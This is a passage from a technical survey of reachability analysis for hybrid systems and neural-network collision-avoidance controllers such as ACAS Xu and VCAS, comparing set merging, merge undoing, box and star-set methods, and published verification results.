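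The test also takes a lot of computation, because each succ requires calculating the continuous motion. In *Refining Abstractions of Hybrid Systems Using Counterexample Fragments*, Fehnker, Clarke and colleagues therefore test only parts of a path where that is enough. Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025) still use the loop in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*. They use a logic solver to propose sequences of switches that lead to an unsafe mode, then compute reachable sets along each sequence to check whether the motion allows it.

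### Undoing a merge

Duggirala and Bak use the same loop to correct merges. Their program first merges freely and marks every merged set and its descendants. If a marked set touches the unsafe region, the program goes back to a merge on the path to that set, splits the merged set into smaller groups and follows each group again. It does not merge these groups again. If the path to the unsafe region contains no merge, the violation is real, and the program can produce a run that shows it.

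In the aircraft encounter from the previous section, for example, such a program would go back to the merge, restore the two original sets and find no collision.

To avoid repeating the whole analysis after each division, the program keeps a graph called AGGDAG, short for "Aggregated Directed Acyclic Graph". Each node represents a visit to a mode. Each arrow represents a switch and carries the range of steps at which that switch can happen. Duggirala and Bak show a graph with the modes "far", "approaching" and "abort":

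| Switch | Steps at which it can happen |
|---|---|
| far to abort | 1 to 112 |
| far to approaching | 109 to 112 |
| approaching to abort | 1 to 91 |

Without merging, as many as 112 + 4 × 91 = 476 sets could enter "abort". Full merging leaves one set for each of the two routes. The merged set on the direct route touches the error region, so the program splits it into one set for steps 1 to 56 and another for steps 57 to 112, and neither touches the region. The set that arrives through "approaching" still touches it. The program can now split either the merge closest to the error, which combines the sets from up to 91 steps, or the merge closest to the start, which combines four sets.

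The smaller groups lie inside the merged set, so they cannot touch a guard or the unsafe region at any step where the merged set did not. The program therefore rechecks them only at the steps in the graph. It can also reuse its simulations, because the motion within a mode is linear and n + 1 simulated runs are enough to calculate how any star in n dimensions moves.

Duggirala and Bak prove that the program returns "safe" if and only if all simulated runs up to the time limit are safe. The proof relies on there being only finitely many merges to undo and on the star sets being exact when no merge is involved. The guarantee is stronger than soundness alone because it also rules out false alarms. But it covers only the states at fixed time steps, a notion from Bak and Duggirala's *Rigorous Simulation-Based Analysis of Linear Hybrid Systems* (2017), so the program can miss a violation between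 two steps. It also puts no useful limit on running time, since in the worst case the program has to undo every merge and process all m^η sets.

### A satellite and a gearbox

Duggirala and Bak first tested the method on a spacecraft that approaches a satellite. If the engines fail at any moment, the spacecraft must drift past without colliding. Such a collision happened in 2005, when NASA's DART spacecraft ran out of propellant and hit the satellite it was meant to meet.

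The model has six variables, and the unsafe region is a 10 m × 10 m box around the satellite. The engines can fail at any time between 70 − r and 70 + r, so the failure time is known if r = 0. The largest window, r = 70, runs from 0 to 140 and, with time steps of 0.25, contains 561 moments at which a set can switch to drifting. Earlier analyses assumed a known failure time or a short interval, or relied on someone to divide a longer interval by hand.

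Each analysis had a one-minute time limit. With convex-hull merging, SpaceEx proved safety up to about r = 25, and up to r = 30 with its most precise settings. With partial merging, it reached about r = 55. Some of the convex-hull runs ended well before the time limit because the merged set touched the unsafe box and the proof failed. The new method proved safety for the full range, r = 70, with time steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

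The comparison is slightly biased towards the new method. SpaceEx covers all moments in continuous time, which takes extra computation, while the new method checks only the time steps. SpaceEx also has about 50 parameters, and better settings than those used may exist. Still, the failed proofs show that merging itself was an obstacle, since more time would not have helped with the settings used.

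The second test is a gearbox in which a sleeve has to slide into a gear and may bounce off it several times first. Each bounce is a switch. A tool competition had used a set of starting positions so small that every run went through the same sequence of bounces. Duggirala and Bak used a set with 250 times the area, which allows many different sequences.

The goal was to find the longest possible delay and the largest total impact, so there was no unsafe region to trigger the undoing of merges. Instead, the program divides a merged set whenever that set can reach more than one guard, which prevents merging from creating bounce sequences that cannot happen. The table gives the results, again with a one-minute limit.

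| Method | Time (s) | Merges undone |
|---|---|---|
| template, undoing the merge closest to the start first | 11.2 | 35 |
| template, undoing the merge with the most states first | 16.1 | 49 |
| template, undoing the latest merge first | 17.6 | 52 |
| box hull, undoing the merge closest to the start first | 10.2 | 38 |
| convex hull, undoing the merge closest to the start first | over 60 | – |
| merging without undoing | over 60 | – |
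| SpaceEx | over 60 | – |

Undoing the earliest merge first probably works best because its error affects every reachable set computed after it. If the program starts with later merges, it often has to undo the earliest one anyway.

The box hull was the fastest because its simple constraints made each linear program easier to solve, even though it is the least precise enclosure and required three more divisions than the template. The exact convex hull ran out of time because its descriptions became too long. Merges don't need to be very precise if the program can undo them, at least when the aim is only to exclude false switches. The box hull still left more false states within each mode.

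When merges were not undone, false states led to false bounces, which produced more sets to merge and therefore more false states, so the sleeve appeared able to bounce forever. The analysis that undid merges showed that the sleeve always engages within about 0.31 seconds. It also found a real run that a hundred random simulations had missed, with seven bounces and the largest possible impact.

### From written guards to a network's decision boundary

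For a neural controller, commands take the place of modes, and a program can mark and undo merges in the same way. Under the rule from the gearbox test, the program would undo a merge whenever the merged set allows several commands. In the obstacle example from the previous section, where merging two intervals made "turn" look possible, this would restore the two intervals and remove the false command. If one of the original intervals already contained positions from both sides of the decision boundary, the branching would be real, and undoing the merge would not remove it. Such branching can start immediately. In a test on the collision-avoidance benchmark VCAS, *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) lists two possible advisories for the first set.

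The main difference is the switching condition. The guards in the satellite and gearbox models are linear inequalities, so a program can intersect a star set with a guard exactly. A network's decision boundary is where two advisories tie for the best score, and it has no known short formula. The boundary is flat within each on/off pattern of the ReLU nodes, but an ACAS Xu prototype has 300 hidden nodes and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Only some of these occur within a given set, though there can be a great many.

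A verifier that divides the set by pattern can keep the result exact. If it only bounds the scores, a false collision can remain even after it has undone every merge, so the "if and only if" guarantee no longer holds.

When a hybrid system switches at an uncertain time, the sets to merge come from consecutive steps and usually lie next to each other, so dividing them into an earlier and a later half gives two compact groups. A neural controller like ACAS Xu decides only at fixed times, and two sets with the same current command may result from different earlier commands. These sets can lie on opposite sides of the ownship, so a program would have to group them by position rather than by time.

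Duggirala and Bak's implementation also does not merge sets that have gone through different sequences of modes. This works for the satellite, which has only a few possible sequences. But when the analysis of a neural controller starts from a single set, every branch has its own sequence of commands, so this rule would prevent all merging. To reduce the number of sets, the analysis has to merge branches with different histories, even though these are the most likely to have a gap between them.

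## Merging by advisory in the 2020 analysis of ACAS Xu

Clavière and colleagues merge branches with different histories in their analysis of ACAS Xu, as long as the same command is now in force in each. Their interest comes from certification. Aviation standards call for developers to specify each piece of software completely and then show that it behaves as specified. A neural network's specification is often just a set of examples, and training does not guarantee that the network will behave as expected. The team therefore tries to prove that the whole closed loop never reaches a collision, without relying on a specification for the network itself.

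Julian and Kochenderfer had analysed the closed loop before, but their method checks only separate instants and includes states that no encounter reaches. Clavière and colleagues start from when the ownship first detects the intruder, follow only what can happen from there, and cover every instant. They describe the result as the first sound safety guarantee for the complete neural-network version of ACAS Xu.

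### Enclosing the motion and the network's choice

Each symbolic state stores its command next to its box, so the analysis keeps track of which positions go with which turn. One large box with a range of turn rates would lose this link.

The software library DynIBEX encloses the motion in two stages. It first looks for a rough box B that contains the motion throughout a short period. If states from the starting box cannot leave B during that period while moving at any rate of change that occurs in B, B contains every real motion. DynIBEX then computes a tighter box for the end of the period with a Runge–Kutta method, a standard numerical integration technique, and enlarges the box to cover the method's error.

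A single rough box for a whole second would be too large for the collision check. Suppose the intruder crosses at a right angle, so that in one second it moves 600 ft sideways and 700 ft backwards relative to the ownship. Two corners of the box around this path are 455 ft from the path, almost the radius of the collision circle. Clavière and colleagues therefore divide each second into ten integration steps and use a separate box for each. The farthest corners are then about 46 ft from the path.

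Large boxes also loosen ReluVal's bounds on the network's scores, so more advisories seem possible. In the false collision in the earlier example, the merged set at one point covers x from −1,500 to 1,500 ft and y from 800 to 1,200 ft. The network's inputs then include bearings from 62 degrees left to 62 degrees right and distances from 800 to 1,921 ft. Several advisories are likely to be possible over these ranges, and each starts a new branch.

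### The merging rule

At the start of each control step, the program counts the symbolic states. If there are more than Γ, it does the following:

1. It groups the symbolic states by command.
2. Within each group, it measures the distance between the centres of every two boxes.
3. It takes the closest pair from any group and replaces it with the smallest box that contains both.
4. It repeats this until only Γ symbolic states remain.

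Sets with different commands stay separate, so Γ must be at least P = 5. A set that combined "strong left" and "strong right" would need two different motions and two different networks.

When there are no separate commands, a program can merge further. *NNV* (2020) describes a verification tool of the same name, whose fast mode encloses all reachable star sets in one box at every time step. This mode took 84 seconds on a cruise-control system with linear motion. The tool's exact mode takes much longer because the number of star sets grows quickly.

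The merged shape in the ACAS Xu analysis is also a box hull, which is looser than a convex hull. Switching to convex hulls would not help by itself, because the analysis passes boxes to both DynIBEX and ReluVal and would have to enclose the hull in a box before the next step.

The distance rule combines feet and radians without rescaling them, so a heading difference of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) counts as much as half a foot. At 600 ft/s, that difference in heading separates two intruders by about 300 ft within a second. The rule also ignores the size of the boxes. It merges two 10 ft wide boxes whose centres are 200 ft apart before it merges two 1,000 ft wide boxes whose centres are 300 ft apart. The small boxes have a 190 ft gap between them, while the large ones overlap and merging them may add no false states.

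These flaws matter less when Γ = 5. If all five commands are present, the program has to reduce every group to a single box, so the order of merging makes no difference. The distances affect the result only when fewer commands are present and some groups can keep more than one box.

### The experiment

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| distance at which the encounter starts | 8,000 ft |
| speed of the ownship | 700 ft/s |
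| speed of the intruder | 600 ft/s |
| command at the start | clear of conflict |
| period under study | 20 s |
| starting cells | 198,764 |
| integration steps per control step | 10 |
| cap on symbolic states, Γ | 5 |
| rounds of splitting | up to 2 |

The starting distance is the assumed range of the ownship's sensors. The intruder can start anywhere on a circle of that radius, with any heading that points into the circle. Clavière and colleagues cut the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the headings on each arc into 316 intervals of 0.01 radians. This gives 629 × 316 = 198,764 cells, and they enclose each cell in its own box. A single starting box would fail immediately, because a box that contains the whole circle also contains its centre, where the ownship is.

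The cells are independent problems, so a computer can work on many in parallel. The cap of five has to apply to each cell separately, because all cells start with "clear of conflict" and a cap on the whole collection would merge them into five huge boxes before the first step.

If the program cannot prove a cell safe, it halves the ranges of x, y and ψ, which gives 2³ = 8 pieces, and analyses each piece. It splits each piece that fails into 8 again, but does not split further. If the cell and all 8 of its pieces fail, the program runs 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 analyses.

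The team measures success by coverage, the percentage of starting states proved safe:

c = (100 / 198,764) × (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64),

where n₀, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of boxes proved safe after zero, one and two rounds of splitting. For example, suppose a cell fails, five of its eight pieces succeed, and 12 of the 24 smaller pieces cut from the other three succeed. The cell then counts as 5/8 + 12/64, or about 81% safe.

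This formula measures shares of boxes, which can differ from shares of starting states. Where the circle runs diagonally, an 80 ft arc goes from one corner of its box to the opposite corner. Half of the eight pieces then contain almost no starting states, but the formula gives them the same weight as the others.

### 90.3% in 12 days

The analysis took about 12 days on a machine with two 12-core processors, an average of about five seconds per starting cell. Clavière and colleagues proved the controller safe for 90.3% of the starting states.

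Coverage was about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. Computing time differed even more: for each 500 ft of the circle, the analysis took about 5 × 10⁴ seconds in those two regions and about 10³ seconds or less elsewhere. Since 500 ft of the circle contain nearly 2,000 cells, this is about 25 seconds per cell in the two regions and about half a second or less elsewhere.

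Clavière and colleagues take this as a sign that the most critical encounters are with intruders coming from one side, not from straight ahead, and suggest producing extra training data for such cases. But the figures mainly show where the analysis has difficulty. A cell fails whenever its enclosures are too loose, even if the aircraft are never in danger, and splitting alone can multiply the time needed to analyze a cell by 73.

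The 90.3% also includes many easy cases. The ownship is faster than the intruder, so an intruder behind it can fall further back even while flying towards it. If the intruder starts directly behind and flies in the same direction, after one second it is 8,100 ft away, which is outside the sensor range, and the program stops following it. The two speeds and the geometry imply that the distance grows from the start in about 31% of the starting states. If the program proved all of these safe, it proved about 86% of the rest safe.

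### How small starting cells limit the harm

Five sets per cell is a severe limit, but the analysis never merges sets from different cells, so it can use almost a million sets in total for the same moment. In the earlier false collision, the program merged one intruder passing on the left with another passing on the right. This analysis would keep the two separate if they came from different starting cells.

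The states from one cell also start close together. They lie on an 80 ft arc, and their headings differ by at most 0.01 radians. If every run from the cell receives the same advisories, the difference in heading adds at most 600 × 0.01 × 20 = 120 ft to the distance between them over 20 seconds. The real positions therefore stay within about 200 ft of each other.

Different advisories can separate the branches further. Suppose the program follows one branch under "clear of conflict" and another under "strong left" for one second, then applies the same advisories to both. Ten seconds later, the branches are nearly 400 ft apart. Merging them then could cause an immediate false collision only if the intruder might really be within a few hundred feet of the collision circle.

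Merging can cause a false collision when two branches turn in opposite directions. After five seconds of "strong left" in one branch and "strong right" in the other, the ownship's two possible positions are about 900 ft apart. If both branches then switch to "clear of conflict", the program may merge them into one box that also covers the space between the two positions. The intruder may be on the ownship's right in one branch and on its left in the other, so the merged box can contain a collision that occurs in neither branch.

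This requires a cell from which both turns seem possible, and smaller cells make that rarer. The starting states form a two-dimensional set, with one dimension for position on the circle and one for heading. A boundary between two decisions usually cuts through this set along a curve. Halving the width of the cells in both dimensions gives four times as many cells, but the curve crosses only about twice as many. Each round of splitting therefore roughly halves the share of cells on the boundary, and two rounds reduce it to about a quarter.

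Smaller cells also give tighter enclosures. Clavière and colleagues note that the equations of motion and the networks' scores are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The chosen command can still jump, however small the cell is. If a cell contains a starting state that leads to a real collision, no amount of splitting can prove the whole cell safe.

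### Why 9.7% remained unproved

Several causes could explain the unproved cells, and the experiment does not separate them.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| merging | repeat the unproved cells with a larger Γ |
| loose bounds on the network's scores | use a more precise network analysis |
| box-shaped sets for the motion | use zonotopes or star sets |
| encounters that last longer than 20 s | extend the period |
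| real collisions | simulate runs from the unproved cells |

Γ = 5 is the smallest cap the rule allows, so it causes the most merging, and Clavière and colleagues report no results for any other value. Rerunning only the failed cells with Γ = 25 would take up to about five times as many propagations for those cells. If a cell succeeded with the higher cap, merging would have been the obstacle. A second failure would be harder to interpret, because the causes affect each other. Loose score bounds add advisories that the controller would never choose, and these create extra branches, which lead to more merging.

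The 20-second limit may also cause some failures. The algorithm returns "safe" only if no set touches the collision circle and all sets have left the 8,000 ft circle by the end. Some harmless encounters take longer than 20 seconds, although Clavière and colleagues consider that long enough at these speeds. Suppose the intruder starts directly to the ownship's right, heading 30 degrees to the left of the ownship's course. If the ownship flies straight, the intruder comes 300 ft closer sideways and falls back 180 ft each second. After 20 seconds it is 2,000 ft to the right and 3,600 ft behind, and it has never been closer than 4,100 ft. It is still inside the 8,000 ft circle, so the algorithm cannot prove this cell safe, however large Γ is.

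If the ownship always flew straight, about 12% of the starting states would lead to encounters longer than 20 seconds, mostly from the two front regions where coverage was lowest. Only 9.7% of the starting states remained unproved, so turns must have ended some of these encounters sooner, unless the program used a less strict test than the published algorithm. In either case, analysing a longer period would be an easy way to check whether the time limit left some states unproved.

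The equations of motion raise another question. In slides for a talk in November 2020, Clavière and colleagues give them as

x′ = −v_int sin ψ,  y′ = v_int cos ψ − v_own,  ψ′ = −u.

Since x and y are measured relative to the ownship's heading, the axes turn with the ownship. The first equation should therefore also include +uy and the second −ux, because a left turn moves everything ahead of the aircraft towards its right. During a strong turn, with an intruder 8,000 ft ahead, the missing uy term is about 420 ft/s. If the program used the equations from the slides, the coverage figures apply to a model in which turning does not correctly change the direction to the intruder. The straight-flight examples above are unaffected, because both terms are zero when u = 0.

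Some of the unproved cells may lead to real collisions, since Bak and Tran later found real collisions with the prototype networks. Clavière and colleagues did not search for any. They list falsification, the search for runs that violate a safety property, as future work. Bak and Tran also object that forward analyses of ACAS Xu have covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. The 2020 analysis covers all directions of approach, but only one speed for each aircraft.

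### Later versions of the analysis

In later publications, the same group changed the network analysis but gave no results for different values of Γ. In *Vérification formelle de la sûreté d’un système contrôlé par réseaux de neurones*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2021) name the tool DeepPoly as an alternative to ReluVal but report no new coverage figures.

Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022), in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques*, compare their tool, now called SAMBA, with NNV and VENMAS. NNV uses zonotopes and star sets. VENMAS represents the problem exactly as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, but works only for linear motion. The team tested the tools on ACAS Xu, on the vertical collision-avoidance system VCAS and on a cart that balances a pole. Each problem consisted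 of a starting state, an uncertainty around it and a time limit. At least one tool solved 97.3% of the 225 problems.

On VCAS, NNV did better than SAMBA because its tighter sets produced fewer false branches, which kept the number of paths from multiplying. More precise sets can therefore reduce the need for merging, but they take more computing time. NNV spent 95% of its time on the motion and only 5% on the networks. VENMAS was even more precise but performed poorly on VCAS with long periods.

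The comparison included two versions of SAMBA with different network analyses, but it does not show how many more ACAS Xu cells would be proved safe with a higher cap. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed a closed-loop version of the ACAS Xu benchmark that would be well suited to measuring this.

### Using the map of unproved cells in flight

Because each starting cell has its own result, Clavière and colleagues can map which cells they proved safe. They propose using the map for monitoring in flight. When an intruder first appears, the aircraft would look up the starting cell and switch to a more robust controller if that cell was not proved safe.

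The map would need little memory: about 25 kB with one bit per cell, or about 1.6 MB with one bit for each of the smallest pieces. A false collision in the analysis would only cause an unnecessary switch, so the monitor could tolerate some imprecision from merging. But the map is valid only for an ownship at 700 ft/s and an intruder that flies straight at 600 ft/s. A usable monitor would need results for many other speeds, and the analysis took 12 days for one pair of speeds.

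The aircraft would also need a backup controller that fits in its memory, and the original lookup table is too large. According to ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2023), the announcement of Clavière's thesis defence, his later work could help build a hybrid controller that combines the networks with the original controller, uses little memory and behaves safely. That work compares the networks' decisions directly with those of the original controller, without using the map of unproved cells.

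## Keeping every branch separate with star sets

An analysis can also keep every branch separate and use more precise sets, so that fewer false branches arise. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did this for ACAS Xu with two verification tools, NNV and nnenum, which both store aircraft states as star sets.

### Pairing each set with its advisory

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended NNV so that it stores each advisory with the set of states that led to it. They illustrate the benefit with a count over ten control steps, assuming the network allows two advisories for every set.

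With pairing, each set has only two successors. Without it, a program keeps separate lists of sets and possible advisories, and combines every set with every advisory. It has one set at the first step and two at the second. By the third step all five advisories are on the list, so the two sets become ten, and the number then grows fivefold at every step.

| Control step | Sets without pairing | Sets with pairing |
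|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 50 | 8 |
| 5 | 250 | 16 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 32 |
| 10 | 781,250 | 512 |

From the second step on, the number at step k is 2 × 5^(k−2) without pairing and 2^(k−1) with it.

Pairing also makes the analysis more precise, because no set has to follow an advisory that only another set can receive.

Pairing never merges two sets into one, so it adds no false states, but the number of sets still doubles at every step in this example. To limit that number, a program has to merge sets or use a representation such as a hybrid zonotope, which can store many sets in one object.

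The saving is also smaller than it looks, because few analyses would work without pairing. Clavière and colleagues already stored each box with its command, so in this example they would have had 512 sets at step ten even before merging.

### How the two tools split sets

NNV cuts the starting region into smaller sets before the analysis begins. If one of these sets later allows several advisories, NNV pairs the whole set with each of them. nnenum starts with the whole region and cuts a set only when several advisories are possible.

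For example, suppose a quantity a ranges from 0 to 2 in some set, "clear of conflict" scores 1 + a, and weak left scores 3 − a. The network chooses the advisory with the lower score, so it chooses "clear of conflict" if a is below 1 and weak left if a is above 1. NNV would follow the whole range from 0 to 2 under both advisories, while nnenum would cut the range at 1 and follow each half under its own advisory.

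To find such cuts, nnenum first quickly over-approximates the network's scores. If the over-approximation leaves only one possible advisory, nnenum keeps the set whole. Otherwise it analyzes the network exactly, node by node, and cuts the star set in two wherever a node could be either on or off. The boundary between two advisories is flat within each final piece, so one more inequality describes it.

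Exact cuts can produce more pieces than there are advisories, because two pieces with the same advisory may have different on/off patterns. But exact cuts also limit branching. Each starting state has exactly one run, so the pieces, traced back to the starting region, divide it without overlapping. Their number depends on how often the network's boundaries actually cross the region. In contrast, the copies that NNV makes of a set overlap.

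### How they enclose the motion

The tools also treat the aircraft's motion differently. The networks need the distance ρ and the angles θ and ψ, but many verification tools cannot directly handle the formulas for computing them. For NNV, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore wrote differential equations for these three quantities and added them to the equations for the two aircraft's positions and headings, giving a system of nine. CORA, a reachability analysis program, encloses the system's non-linear motion. Since distance and position are now separate variables, the enclosure can contain distances that do not match the positions.

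nnenum uses only the six variables for position and heading. It simulates runs from within each set and uses them to approximate ρ, θ and ψ by linear functions. The error of such an approximation depends on the size of the set. If the intruder is 43,736 ft straight ahead and the set of ownship positions is 10,000 ft wide, a linear function that is exact at the centre gives the same distance across the whole width. The real distance at either end is 285 ft greater. Halving the width reduces this error to about 71 ft.

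Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give no bound for the linearisation error. Without one, nnenum's sets may miss some reachable states, so its "safe" verdict is not strictly sound. nnenum also computes the sets only at the control steps, while NNV can cover the time between them.

### Ten encounters

The team tested both tools on ten equal-altitude encounters chosen to put the aircraft on a collision course. In nine of them, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because aviation rules usually keep opposing traffic at different altitudes.

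| Encounter | Where the intruder starts | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left abeam | left | 955 | 1,050 | 43,736 |
| intruder tail chase | behind | 463 | 900 | 43,736 |
| right gaining | behind, right | 100 | 200 | 43,736 |
| left gaining | behind, left | 205 | 600 | 43,736 |
| left closing | ahead, left | 362 | 300 | 43,736 |
| right abeam | right | 609 | 750 | 43,736 |
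| right isosceles | ahead, right | 1,146 | 1,145 | 87,472 |
| right closing | ahead, right | 636 | 450 | 43,736 |
| ownship tail chase | ahead | 497 | 60 | 43,736 |
| head-on | ahead | 600 | 600 | 120,000 |

The ownship can start up to 5,000 ft to either side of its nominal position and up to 200 ft ahead or behind. The speeds, the headings and the intruder's position are fixed. The controller chooses an advisory every two seconds, whereas ACAS Xu chooses one every second. The team chose two seconds as a compromise, because very frequent changes could make the aircraft swing back and forth and very rare ones could lead to a crash.

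If neither aircraft turned, the listed speeds and positions would lead to a collision after about 100 seconds in eight of the encounters and after about 437 seconds in "left closing". In "right gaining", the aircraft would pass about 4,500 ft apart, because the ownship's listed speed is 100 ft/s rather than the 116 ft/s that the team's formula gives.

A hundred seconds are 50 control steps, so the analysis is possible only because most sets allow just one advisory at most steps.

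Both tools found all ten encounters safe, and the ownship always stayed much further from the intruder than the required 500 ft. When the intruder came from one side, the ownship turned towards the other. In the head-on encounter it turned right. In the ownship tail chase, where the ownship catches up with a much slower intruder, the reachable states split into two paths. The ownship passed on the left if it started more than about 2,000 ft to the left of its nominal position, and on the right otherwise.

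If a program merged these two paths while both were under "clear of conflict", it would find the same kind of false collision as in the earlier example of two sets on opposite sides. Star sets alone would not prevent this, because they are also convex.

The average time per encounter was 172 seconds for nnenum and 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours, for NNV. All ten encounters took nnenum about half an hour and NNV about 16 days. NNV took roughly 800 times as long, a difference of about three orders of magnitude, although Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say four in their conclusion. They also convert the times into the number of simulations that would take equally long. This number is 0.13 per square foot of the starting region for nnenum and 114 for NNV, a ratio of about 900.

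They attribute the difference mainly to how the tools split sets and enclose the motion. Neither tool merges sets, so merging doesn't explain the factor of 800. The comparison does show that following every branch can be quick if a tool splits sets only where it has to, but some of nnenum's speed comes from leaving out the error bounds and the time between control steps.

NNV had more serious trouble in an earlier version of the study. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that NNV ran out of memory on the intruder tail chase when the ownship's position was uncertain in both directions, because the sets kept splitting. They therefore varied only the sideways position in that encounter. To save time, they also started NNV further along the flight path, at a point where the ownship would still receive "clear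 of conflict" for at least two more steps.

### Where the tools disagree

The tools produced different advisories at one step in two encounters, the intruder tail chase and the head-on. In the head-on encounter, for example, nnenum found only "clear of conflict" for the first set, while NNV also found "weak right" for some states near the centre.

Over-approximation in NNV could explain an extra advisory, but the two tools' simulations also differed. The team ran 1,000 random simulations per encounter in each. In eight encounters, the ownship's sideways position differed by less than a foot in every run. In the head-on encounter, it differed by 72 ft on average and by up to 271 ft. In the intruder tail chase, the average difference was 243 ft and the maximum was about 1,100 ft, more than twice the radius of the collision circle.

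Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest different solvers or slightly different motion models as possible causes. The geometry may explain why only these two encounters are affected. In both, one of the network's input angles starts at exactly π (180 degrees), where the allowed range wraps around to −π. A tiny numerical difference can therefore move the input from one end of the range to the other, and the network may then choose a different advisory.

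This did not change the verdict because the aircraft stayed far enough apart. It could in a closer encounter, and at least one of the two proofs would then apply to a slightly different system from the one that flies.

### Does this beat the analysis that merged boxes?

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compare their results with those of Clavière and colleagues, who merged boxes and proved only about 75% of the starting states safe for intruders from the front left and front right. The star-set tools covered the whole starting region in all seven encounters with an intruder from the side, and took about as long on these as on the other three encounters. But the problems in the two studies were quite different.

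| | Boxes with merging (2020) | Star sets without merging |
|---|---|---|
| starting positions | all directions, 8,000 ft away | ten regions of 10,000 × 400 ft |
| distance to the intruder | 8,000 ft | about 44,000 to 120,000 ft |
| headings | all that lead into the circle | one per encounter |
| speeds | one pair | ten pairs |
| control step | 1 s | 2 s |
| times checked | every moment | control steps only (nnenum) |
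| network analysis | ReluVal | star sets |

The distance probably matters most. In the 2020 analysis, a head-on intruder reaches the ownship after about six seconds, and a strong turn moves the ownship less than 700 ft sideways in that time. The ownship has to stay at least 500 ft from the intruder, so even a good controller has little room for error, and slightly oversized enclosures can produce a false collision. In the ten encounters, the controller has at least 100 seconds.

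The directions do not match either. Only three of the seven encounters from the side start with the intruder ahead of the ownship. In the other four, it starts level with the ownship or behind it, where Clavière and colleagues proved at least 85% of the starting states safe.

Checking only at control steps also makes the task easier. In the head-on encounter, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by 2,400 ft per control step, so an intruder could cross the collision circle between two checks. The large distances in the results make this unlikely here, but the check is weaker than the one from 2020.

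The comparison therefore does not show how much merging reduced precision. Measuring that would require running the same tool on the same starting sets with and without merging.

The ten results also provide little evidence about the safety of ACAS Xu as a whole. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not aim for complete coverage, and two of them, Bak and Tran, found real collisions with the same prototype networks in other encounters.

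### Verse with nnenum

nnenum can also work as one part of a larger program. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, combine it with Verse, a Python library for analysing several moving agents at once. Their program keeps a queue of sets that it still has to process, each with the current commands of both aircraft. It repeats these steps:

1. Take a set from the queue.
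2. Use Verse to compute a reach tube, which contains the states that the aircraft can pass through during the next second.
3. Check the tube for safety.
4. Use nnenum to find all advisories that are possible next.
5. Add a new entry to the queue for each possible combination of commands.

The intruder always flies straight, so the program adds one entry to the queue for each advisory the ownship could receive. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe no merging, so the queue can grow exponentially. Verse saves some work by reusing earlier results.

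They analysed two encounters in which the ownship can start anywhere on a line 2,000 ft long. In the first, which lasts 96 seconds, none of the reach tubes meets the intruder's path. In the second, which lasts 100 seconds, about half of them do. This does not prove that a collision is possible, because two aircraft can cross the same point at different times.

The positive result is also weaker than a strict proof. Verse simulates a number of runs to estimate how quickly neighbouring runs move apart, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report no running times, so their study doesn't show how much computing time it takes to keep all branches.

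### The ARCH competition

A yearly competition at the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems compares tools for closed loops with neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) give its recent results. VerticalCAS (VCAS), which tells the ownship to climb or descend, is the only one of the twelve benchmarks with a controller that chooses from a list of advisories.

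VCAS has nine advisories and nine small networks, one for each previous advisory. The intruder starts between 129 and 133 ft below the ownship, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. The aircraft must be more than 100 ft apart vertically after each of the next ten one-second steps.

For most advisories, the pilot can choose from three accelerations, and the original task is to prove safety for every choice. The organisers also allow a simpler version in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Combining these two strategies with four rates of descent gives eight problems. The table shows the 2026 results, except for NNV, which last took part in 2025. All tools ran on the same server.

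| Tool | Problems | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Time per problem (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
| CROWN-Reach | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 2 | 2 | under 0.001 to 0.02 |
| NNV (2025) | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 to 5.4 |

The tools' results agree on every problem they tried. JuliaReach used only the middle acceleration. Another participant, immrax, listed no result for VCAS in either year.

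Neither report mentions merging for this benchmark, and there is little to merge. The starting altitudes span only 4 ft, each problem fixes the rate of descent and the rule for the acceleration, and the motion from one step to the next is linear. At every step, CROWN-Reach checks that the network can choose only one advisory, so it never has more than one set. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for a controller that switches between networks, so their teams wrote special programs for VCAS. JuliaReach's code page, *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, shows a function that passes a whole set of states through the network for the previous advisory to find the next advisory.

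Half of the problems hardly test the networks. If the ownship starts 129 ft above the intruder and descends at 25.5 ft/s, even the strongest climb allowed, an acceleration of about 10.7 ft/s², leaves only 99.5 ft between the aircraft after two steps. At 28.5 ft/s the distance is even smaller. A single simulation is enough to find such a violation, which helps explain the very short times.

No tool has a reported result for the original task, in which the pilot can choose a different acceleration at every step. Even if the network always allowed only one advisory, ten steps with three choices each could produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. JuliaReach solved one of its safe problems in about a millisecond. At that speed, checking all the sequences for one rate of descent would take about a minute, so a tool could probably keep every branch separate over ten steps.

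## Covering the state space with fixed cells

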